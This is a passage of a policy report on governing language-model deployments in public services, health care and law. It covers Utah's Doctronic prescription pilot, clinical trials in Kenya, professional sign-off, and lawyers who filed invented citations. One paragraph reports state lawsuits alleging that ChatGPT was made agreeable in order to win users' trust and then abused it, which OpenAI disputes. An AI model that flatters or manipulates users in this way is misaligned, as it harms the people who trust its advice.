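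The paper also offers, for public debate, a stricter rule that would ban by law any system whose own engineers cannot explain why it produces certain outputs. Taken literally, this would probably exclude every current large language model, even for routine work that counts as suitable under the grid, so an office would struggle to follow both.

The two frameworks could lead to different decisions about standard refusal letters. The Council's would allow them, with enhanced safeguards, if there was good evidence of a benefit. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would leave room to decline them even then. Neither framework sets a maximum error rate. Task variability is a rough substitute, since models tend to fail more on unusual cases, but two models can have very different error rates on the same routine task. An office would do well to start with the Council's screening questions and then use its own test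 results.

### Suspending and retiring a model in use

An office should suspend a model when the evidence that justified using it no longer holds. Grounds for suspension include an unannounced update, a sharp fall in the number of planted errors that adjudicators catch, or the departure of the only person qualified to review the drafts. If an error could do irreversible harm, the office should suspend the model before investigating. For less serious uses, it could keep using the model under a tighter limit while it finds the cause.

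The Council on Criminal Justice calls for a full reassessment of a system when its core functions change, it is used for a new purpose or population, it makes systematic errors, a concern about rights arises or the law changes. Substantial-risk systems also need a full reassessment every year. If the reassessment puts a system in the prohibited class, the agency has to stop operating it immediately.

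Retiring a model is appropriate when the office cannot restore the missing evidence or control, or when the model's benefits do not justify its remaining risk. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause for public systems that make decisions about people. The public body would evaluate the system after perhaps three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing. Under this clause, a system might keep running if the body missed the evaluation date. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's sunset clause is stricter, because a high-risk system would lose its authorisation and have to stop unless the responsible body renewed it.

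For systems already in use, the Council tells agencies to ask whether they would approve the system if it were proposed today. An agency may keep a system that would now fall under "generally avoid" if no alternative exists and the strongest available safeguards are in place, but it should not renew the contract without a review by its leadership. This is more lenient than the treatment of a new proposal, which is understandable because an agency may no longer have the staff to do the work by hand. But it also rewards an agency for installing a doubtful system before anyone assesses it, which is a good reason to require the assessment before the first contract.

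### The errors that people already make

The most serious objection to declining is that the existing process may be worse. Adjudicators also give wrong appeal dates, and few offices have tested how often. An office that requires 300 error-free cases from a model but none from its staff may be choosing a familiar process that harms more claimants.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used a language model to advise clinicians. The physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In another 118 consultations (8.0%), they found that the tool had led clinicians to remove all the risk in their first notes. Counting only the model's errors would have missed this benefit, which was about as common as the harm.

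The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to record the error rate, fairness and safeguards of their current practice, and then judge how the AI system would change them. It also tells them to compare AI with the best other use of the same money. For the benefits office, that might be a checklist for staff and a program that calculates appeal dates, which could work better than either the model or the current process.

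The objection gives the office a reason to measure its staff's performance, but it doesn't show that the model performs better. A trial can compare the staff with the model, and the Kenyan trials show why it should measure outcomes. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that a study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a language-model assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial in 16 of the company's clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the assistant, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

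Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinicians had the assistant, but the trial did not establish that patients did better. It does make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

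The study by Agweyu and colleagues could not settle whether the model affected rare, severe harm. They report that detecting modest differences in such events might take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled. An institution may therefore never learn whether its model or its staff are safer with respect to these harms. Evidence on patient outcomes of any kind is still scarce. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, included 11 studies, of which five reported outcomes for patients.

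The benefits office could run a smaller comparison. Suppose its staff make serious errors in 2% of letters and the model in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the office would need to check about 2,300 letters of each kind, which would take about 770 hours. A comparison of 300 letters of each kind would probably be inconclusive.

A model with the same error rate as human adjudicators would still be less safe. Forty adjudicators make different mistakes, while one model may give the same wrong deadline to every seasonal worker. Adjudicators can also explain a decision to a claimant and learn from the appeal. These differences justify holding a model to a somewhat higher standard than the staff, but they do not justify rejecting one that careful measurement shows to be much more accurate.

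Regulators have begun to use the same comparison. In Utah, a system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require the system to have access to a patient's existing health record, and compares this requirement with the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair only if doctors' renewals are acceptably safe with that information, and the fact that doctors commonly work that way does not prove that they are.

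### People who go without

Declining a model can leave someone with no service. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Kenyan patients often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma and no senior colleague to ask, and refusing to give that officer a model does not make a physician available.

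*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and is meant to help patients who face a shortage of providers or cannot afford a visit. If such a system is refused, someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and has a stroke will not appear in any database of AI incidents. Because the harm from a refusal is hard to see, a committee that worries about blame will tend to refuse too often.

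This objection is right that the harm from declining deployment should count in the decision. The benefits office should estimate how many claimants would wait longer for money without the model, and how the delay would harm them. But a particular model may not relieve the shortage. Claimants gain little if the model needs so much checking that they wait as long as before. People with the least access to help also gain little from an untested service, and they are often the least able to notice an error and contest it.

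A reversible pilot is often the best option. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review Doctronic's first 250 renewal decisions in each class of drug before the system may renew prescriptions in that class on its own. The system passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Reviewers check 10% of cases after the first phase and later carry out random audits, according to HLTH (2026).

The early results do not support removing physician review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Some of the disagreements may be matters of judgement, but the results are far from the 250 reviews without a serious error that would have put the plausible error rate below about 1.2%. The sample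 was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has started an independent review.

A state can end such a programme, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong drug. A pilot is fully reversible only if individual errors can also be reversed or someone catches them before they cause harm. Legara and colleagues also warn that stopping becomes politically difficult once an institution has launched a pilot and committed money to it. Before the pilot begins, the office should therefore write down the end date and the results that would stop it. It should also keep enough staff to take the work back. The Council on Criminal Justice asks for at least six months of piloting for substantial-risk systems, followed by a formal decision on whether to continue.

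### Staff who use unapproved tools

If an office refuses to provide a model, staff may use one on their own phones. The office then has no contract with the supplier, no log of what staff entered, no tested version and no planned review. Refusing could therefore leave claimants less safe than approving a mediocre tool would.

Unapproved use is common. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools to clinicians, surveyed US health-care professionals. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) reports that 40% had encountered an unauthorised tool at work without using it, and another 17% had used one. According to Wolters Kluwer, one in ten said they had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, and half of respondents cited a need for faster workflows.

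A second survey found higher use. *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a general tool such as ChatGPT for work in the previous month, and 39% used one at least weekly. Common tasks included writing letters to patients. The sample was small, and some of the staff may have had permission.

Neither survey shows that refusals cause unapproved use, because neither compares hospitals that offer an approved tool with hospitals that don't. Curiosity was also a common motive among clinicians, and an approved tool might not satisfy it. Staff who have an approved tool may still prefer a different one.

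An office can estimate how much unapproved chatbot use would make declining the worse choice. Suppose an approved model would draft all 4,000 refusal letters, with serious errors in 1%, and adjudicators would catch a third of those errors. About 27 bad letters would go out. If the office declined, and staff secretly used equally accurate chatbots and didn't check the drafts, they would have to write about 2,700 letters that way to do as much harm. If the chatbots were wrong 3% of the time because they lacked the current regulations, about 900 letters would be enough. This estimate leaves out errors in letters that staff write themselves and the loss of privacy when someone pastes in a case file.

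The objection is therefore stronger against banning all AI than against declining one use. An office can bar a model from drafting refusals and still give staff an approved tool for emails and award letters. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* points out that leaders need to learn why staff use such tools. For example, adjudicators may be pasting refusals into a chatbot because they don't have enough time to finish their work, and a stricter policy would not change that.

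The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a written policy on general-purpose tools that lists permitted and prohibited tasks, restricts what staff may enter, and requires them to review the output and record that they used AI. An office needs such a policy even if it has declined every product it was offered.

### Who decides, and who may appeal

The person who wants a model to clear a backlog should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. Legara and colleagues propose that a team of technical staff, compliance experts, front-line workers and an outside reviewer assess the institution before it authorises a pilot. Under the Council's framework, an agency's head or an equivalent authority approves each substantial-risk system in writing, and the agency's lawyers can recommend rejection. Under the Australian standard, the person accountable for the system gives the final authorisation.

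Mackenzie-Gray Scott goes further and proposes an independent British authority that could block deployments across the public sector. This would help where a department has already promised ministers savings and cannot easily judge its own project. But the authority would need enough specialists to understand thousands of local uses, so a benefits office would still have to make most decisions itself.

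People with relevant knowledge also need to hear about a proposal early enough to object. In Utah, clinicians in charge of medical licensing said the prescription pilot had taken them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client preferred to try AI first. An office could let its lawyer or most senior adjudicator pause a deployment until the director answers the objection in writing.

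Claimants should be able to challenge the use of a model as well as the result in their own case. The Australian standard provides for both. But few claimants can tell that a model has made the same mistake in hundreds of letters, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that they should not have the burden of finding such problems. A legal aid group or a claimants' association could bring the challenge instead, if the office publishes which models it uses and why.

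Decisions not to deploy a model need an appeal process too. Staff who would have used it, and groups that represent people on the waiting list, should be able to ask for a fresh decision. The supplier may submit evidence but should have no vote.

### What should reopen a refusal

Abandoned systems often return. Chappidi and Singh note that Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several practitioners in their survey expected to revive a project when they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reconsidering a system, which are easiest to set while people still remember why they stopped it.

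| Reason for declining | Evidence that should reopen the decision | Evidence that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use | A change in the law, or a design that counsel confirms is lawful | Other offices already do it |
| Irreversible harm, found too late | A check that reveals errors before the harm occurs | A better average score |
| Nobody to supervise | A named, qualified person with hours in the budget | A plan to recruit |
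| Unknown error rate | Enough tests on representative cases | A supplier's benchmark results |
| Unenforceable limits | A software block that testers fail to get around | A stricter instruction to staff |
| No way to contest | A reason the claimant can check, and an official who can change the result | A fluent explanation written by the model |
| A simpler tool is enough | A measured share of cases that the simpler tool gets wrong | A demonstration of what the model can do |

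A decision to decline deployment can go out of date, because a new model may handle cases that the last one failed. The office could keep the test cases that led it to decline and run them on a new model once or twice a year. If the model passes, the office should reopen the decision without waiting for an appeal, and start with a small pilot.

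## Controls in health care and legal practice

A hospital or law firm that uses a model already has people who must answer for the result. A doctor signs the prescription and a lawyer signs the brief, and either can lose their licence for careless work. Regulators in both fields rely heavily on the professional who signs to catch the model's mistakes, so they tolerate models that hardly anyone outside the provider has checked.

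A licensed supervisor has training in the field, authority to reject a draft and a personal reason to do so, but may lack the time to check it or the facts that the model left out. The supervisor's signature is therefore a compensating control only if the supervisor has checked the work and the check can find the kind of error the model makes.

### Medical records

Many US doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists this among the benefits clinicians can already get when the work is done well. The doctor who signs the note was in the room, so she knows things that aren't in the draft. If the draft omits a patient's remark about chest pain when climbing stairs, she may well notice if she reads it straight after the visit, but by evening, after twenty more patients,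 she may have forgotten the remark.

A discharge summary is hard to check because the doctor who signs it may have met the patient only that morning, and the summary covers a week of other people's work. She can compare each statement with the chart, but she will probably not look for a penicillin allergy that the summary doesn't mention.

In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on using AI tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they can validate it locally. Hospitals should then monitor the tool in proportion to its risk. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, adds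 that hospitals should report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body. Pooled reports could expose an omission that any one hospital sees too rarely to recognise.

A hospital that tested a tool on its own patients' records would reach level 3 on the working scale of audit levels. But hospitals can interpret the guidance flexibly, as HIT Consultant (2025) reported when the Joint Commission was planning a voluntary certification. This flexibility makes the guidance usable for a small rural hospital, but following it is therefore not evidence of any particular detection rate.

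From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how developers built a predictive tool or how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the contract.

### Advice to clinicians

US device law treats the clinician's judgement as a substitute for the regulator's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute excludes some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its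 recommendation, and must not be intended as her primary basis for diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA doesn't regulate the software as a device if it meets all the conditions.

Checking the model's stated basis works as a substitute when that basis reveals the error. If a model recommends an antibiotic and cites a treatment guideline and a recent kidney test, the doctor can look up both. But if the model never received the note about the patient's allergy to that antibiotic, the basis will look complete even though the recommendation is dangerous. Doctors may also miss a visible error. In the CORA trial, they often gave up a right answer when the model's sources seemed to support a wrong one.

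The January 2026 guidance also relies more on the clinician than before. The FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A doctor who sees only one option doesn't have to choose between alternatives and can accept it, unless she has already formed her own view. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

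Liability is supposed to make doctors check carefully, but it may also push them to agree with the model. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to follow a flag she thinks is wrong.

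The effect was smaller when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, with only 48.8% siding with the patient. A hospital that measures and records a tool's false-alarm rate may therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk when they disagree with the tool. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The participants were members of the public judging short written cases, so real juries, who hear experts and argue with one another, might respond differently.

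### Advice to patients

When a model advises a patient directly, no professional signs off on the advice. The FDA generally treats decision-support software for patients and caregivers as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. But device status depends on the maker's intended use, so a general chatbot that answers medical questions can fall outside the device rules.

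Some states require a professional to be involved. Illinois bars AI systems from performing or advertising therapy on their own, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Licensed practitioners there may use AI tools only if they review and approve any therapeutic output. The law lets the state act against a company that sells an "AI therapist", but it probably does less for someone who tells an ordinary chatbot about their depression.

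States have begun to use consumer-protection law against general chatbots. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

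Even if the states win, a lawsuit comes after the patient has been harmed, much like review on appeal. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website needs a control that works before harm occurs. It could limit the chatbot to appointments and directions, and have the software send a nurse any message that mentions a symptom.

### Denials of care

Insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and several states require a professional to make any denial. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. A rule listed in the *State AI Health Tracker* doesn't mention AI but covers it by requiring a clinical peer reviewer to make the decision. That reviewer may have to come from the same profession and specialty as the patient's own clinician.

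Such laws ensure that someone signs a decision, but not that they review it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an older kind of software to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors were licensed, but their licenses gave patients almost no protection.

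### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's trial with the company Doctronic tests what happens when the professional gradually becomes less involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the plan.

A patient proves who they are and uploads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about the reason for the drug, its effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

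| Phase | Cases | Physician's review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Descriptions of the trial differ on these numbers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the differences. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so a separate threshold for each class would mean up to 2,250 reviews before issue instead of 250.

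Counting by class is also the better design. The list includes vitamin E, the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can be dangerous for people with certain heart conditions. Many correct vitamin renewals are no evidence that the system renews blood thinners correctly. The agreement also lists the results to measure at each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but its review plan sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

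The third phase would be slow to detect a new fault. The service received 2,317 requests from January to September, about 257 a month, according to data that Nonalgorithmic cites. At that pace, physicians would check at most 13 to 26 renewals a month. If an update caused serious errors in 1% of renewals, a month's sample would have only a 12% to 23% chance of including such an error.

#### What the results show

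Doctronic publicly cites 97% agreement with physicians, although the first reviewers agreed in 91% of cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and the 97% includes every renewal that either physician accepted.

Both physicians also judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had started to feel dizzy and the AI's questions didn't bring this out, neither physician would have known. The agreement rate therefore shows how well the system reasons from its own interview, but reveals little about what the interview missed. A better test would have a physician question a random sample of patients again, without seeing the AI's notes, and compare the answers.

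Physicians also thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined a renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the reviews so far cover the more cautious version, so the company would need new reviews for the additional approvals.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Nonalgorithmic later reported that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests, and that Doctronic still claimed no adverse events.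 By the 3/n rule, even after 600 renewals without harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 200, assuming Doctronic would hear about every patient who was harmed.

#### The objection from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately. It argued on clinical grounds that every refill requires reassessment, since a patient may have developed side effects, started a conflicting drug or stayed for years on a treatment that no longer suits them. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

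The board describes how doctors should renew prescriptions, which may differ from what they do. In its proposal, Doctronic says clinicians often renew without any clinical contact. If so, the AI asks more questions than many human prescribers. But the prescriber at the patient's usual clinic can see the chart, which may include a kidney test the patient has forgotten. The state has since tightened the requirements on health records and removed one drug from the list, according to its slides.

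Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a clinician for relying on the AI if the clinician only appears as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. Patients can still sue for harm. Pharmacists can normally assume that the clinician named on a prescription has risked their licence by approving it, but in these cases nobody has. The agreement partly compensates for this by requiring a clear label on every AI renewal, so the pharmacist knows to check it more carefully and can send the case to a physician.

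In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the prescription trial, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

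In its slides, the state raises the idea of licensing an AI system much like a physician, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and later enforcement by the licensing division. The comparison is imperfect because a company can replace its model the week after the residency ends, so a licence would have to apply to a fixed version.

### What would count as review

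On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft language for a law on clinical AI, which the legislature could consider in 2027. It contains an unusually exact definition of a professional's review. As Nonalgorithmic summarises it, a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Five practices don't count:

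- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- making sure that the software worked or that nobody left a field blank, and nothing more;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

By this definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic trial includes meaningful review, and only if the physicians have enough time and information. Review in the second phase comes too late, and in the third it covers only a sample. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

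The draft makes two of the supervisor's needs, time and information, legal conditions, which the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly do. It doesn't specify how much of either is enough. A hospital could make these conditions more concrete by recording how long each review takes and what the reviewer opened. A physician who approves sixty notes in ten minutes has plainly not had enough time, whatever the minimum may be.

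The draft also divides liability according to what the clinician could see. A clinician who acts on a wrong output is presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer can rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer, who chose the tool and decided what information reaches it. In the discharge-summary case, the doctor would probably escape liability for the missing allergy, but the hospital might not. That seems right, because only the hospital and its supplier could have sent the older notes to the model.

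### A lawyer's duty to check

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory and interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and they remain responsible for work that calls for professional judgement. Before they submit anything to a court, they must review the tool's output and correct its errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority, meaning a decision that the court has to follow.

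How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. Test results can therefore replace some review, as they would under the harm formula. But the opinion doesn't specify how large the test should be. If the lawyer checks 30 contracts and finds no serious errors, the true rate of summaries with serious errors could still be nearly 10%, or about 190 in a deal with 2,000 contracts.

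The opinion also requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, and standard wording in the engagement letter isn't enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for time spent reviewing a draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule long predates language models and needs no amendment to cover their use. Courts elsewhere have taken the same view. For example, the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it and holds them responsible for the final product.

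### Invented citations

Lawyers have cited hundreds of invented court decisions in their filings, although these should be the easiest serious error for them to catch. Every real decision has a name, a court and a date, and searching a legal database takes a minute or two. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of cases in which a court found or strongly implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. The list had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has kept growing.

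| Case | What the court received | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Six invented decisions | $5,000 fine |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | About nine wrong citations out of 27, at least two to cases that don't exist | About $31,100 in costs |
| *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (London, 2025) | 18 non-existent cases out of 45 | Referral of the solicitor to the regulator |
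| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Invented citations in two motions | Three lawyers removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | 21 invented quotations out of 23 in one brief | $10,000 fine |

In several of these cases, more than one professional could have looked up the citations, but each left it to someone else. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* had not done the research, and the colleague who had done it asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* relied on his client's research. In *Johnson*, one lawyer added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft without following the firm's policy on AI use, and nobody looked up the citations before filing.

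Opposing lawyers don't always catch such errors, even though they have every reason to look for them. In *Noland*, they failed to notice the invented quotations, and the court refused to award them their fees. In *Lacey*, the retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the citations had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he tried to read the decisions.

These cases don't show how often a lawyer's signature works as a control. The list includes many people who represented themselves, and it leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing or that nobody noticed. US federal trial courts alone receive several hundred thousand new cases a year, so most lawyers may well be checking. But the list does show that the threat of losing a licence doesn't reliably make lawyers do even a two-minute search. The judge in *Johnson* concluded that fines and public embarrassment were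 not enough of a deterrent. More importantly for institutions, the High Court in London, which decided *Al-Haroun* together with a similar case, held that guidance alone was insufficient and called on the leaders of the profession to take practical measures.

A law firm can automate citation checks at low cost. Its filing software could look up every citation in a legal database and block the filing until a lawyer has located and opened any case that the search didn't find. The check would then no longer depend on an associate remembering the policy.

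### Judges and machine evidence

Judges face the same temptation and are less likely to be corrected. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order because it relied on cases that don't exist. The winning side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The same year, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings and later said that members of their staff had used AI.

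Wingate's new procedure is a good example of a check that leaves evidence it was done. A second law clerk reviews each draft, and staff attach a printout of every cited case to the final version. The judge can quickly see whether someone has found the cases, but can't tell from the printouts whether anyone has read them.

In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in which it warned judges against handing decisions over to AI and recommended that users verify everything AI produces. California required any state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025 covering confidential information and the correction of false output. Both approaches rely on each court's own procedures and on appeals, which are expensive, rather than on a judge's fear of losing a licence.

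Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness must convince the judge that their opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the other side can then cross-examine them. If a party offers a model's output as evidence without an expert, there may be nobody to question. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same standard of reliability, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

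The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, after an advisory committee backed it eight to one, with the Justice Department opposed. The comment period ended in February 2026. The rule also needs the Supreme Court's approval, and on this timetable it can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Some critics worry that it would encourage parties to do without experts. The rule is still instructive because it would require a party to show that the system is reliable. That calls for the kind of evidence an audit provides, and a lawyer's signature on the exhibit would not be enough.

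### Checking what is stated and finding what is missing

Errors that leave fewer signs in the draft are harder to find. The times below are rough guesses for checking one legal brief with 30 citations and one hospital discharge summary.

| Error | Legal example | Medical example | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented item | A case that doesn't exist | A test the patient never had | A minute or two for each item |
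| Real item, wrongly described | A case that decided the opposite | A normal result described as abnormal | Up to 15 minutes to read each source |
| Missing item | A precedent against the client | An allergy, or a symptom the patient mentioned | A new search, with no clear end |

Looking up all 30 cases takes half an hour to an hour, and reading the relevant passages takes up to seven and a half hours. Both jobs end when the lawyer reaches the last citation. The search for a missing precedent has no definite end, because finding nothing after three hours could mean that there isn't one or that she used the wrong search terms.

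A professional's signature offers limited protection, even when the professional is diligent, because checking what a model wrote may not reveal what it left out. In Wu and colleagues' tests of medical advice, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a doctor who checked only the statements in the advice, even perfectly, would have caught less than a fifth of them.

A professional's detection rate can fall as models improve. Suppose a law firm's AI drafts contain 100 serious errors a year, of which 40 are invented or misdescribed cases and 60 are missing precedents. The lawyers catch 38 of the first kind and 6 of the second, for a detection rate of 44%. The supplier then connects the model to a legal database, which eliminates the first kind of error. The same lawyers, working just as carefully, now catch 6 errors out of 60, or 10%. The drafts look much better, but the number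 of errors that reach a court hardly changes, falling from 56 to 54. A firm that had tested its lawyers only with planted false citations would have measured a detection rate of nearly 100% and had no reason to suspect that they overlook most missing precedents.

### Making omissions visible

Requiring a professional to sign off on a language model's output can catch many of the visible errors if the institution provides the time and sources to check it. Omissions are harder to see in the output itself, so the institution has to give the professional something to compare it with.

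| Work that someone signs | What the signer can check | What else the institution can add |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation note | Statements, and omissions she remembers | A copy for the patient to read and correct |
| Discharge summary | Statements against the chart | An allergy and medicines list copied directly from the record, without the model |
| Repeat prescription | The listed drugs and doses | Recent test results from the clinic, and a pharmacist's check |
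| Contract summary | Clauses the summary mentions | A form that requires an answer for each kind of clause, including "none found" |
| Court brief | Cited cases and quotations | A search by a colleague who hasn't read the draft |

Of these controls, a form with an entry for every required item probably takes the fewest resources. If a discharge summary must contain the line "Allergies", a model that might otherwise have left allergies out has to write something, such as "none recorded", which the doctor can compare with the chart. The form works only for omissions that someone foresaw, so it would not prompt for an unusual symptom that matters to a particular patient.

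The patient can help check the note, because she knows what she told the doctor and has a strong interest in its accuracy. But a patient who is very ill or doesn't read the language of the note may not be able to check it, so a hospital should not rely on her as its only protection against errors.

Before relying on these controls, an institution can test the model for omissions. A law firm could take 50 finished cases in which it knows the decisive precedents, give the model the facts, and count how many of those precedents it fails to find. A hospital could give the model old charts and count how many known allergies it misses. These tests would show how often an unaudited model leaves out important information, which a professional who reads only finished drafts would struggle to discover.

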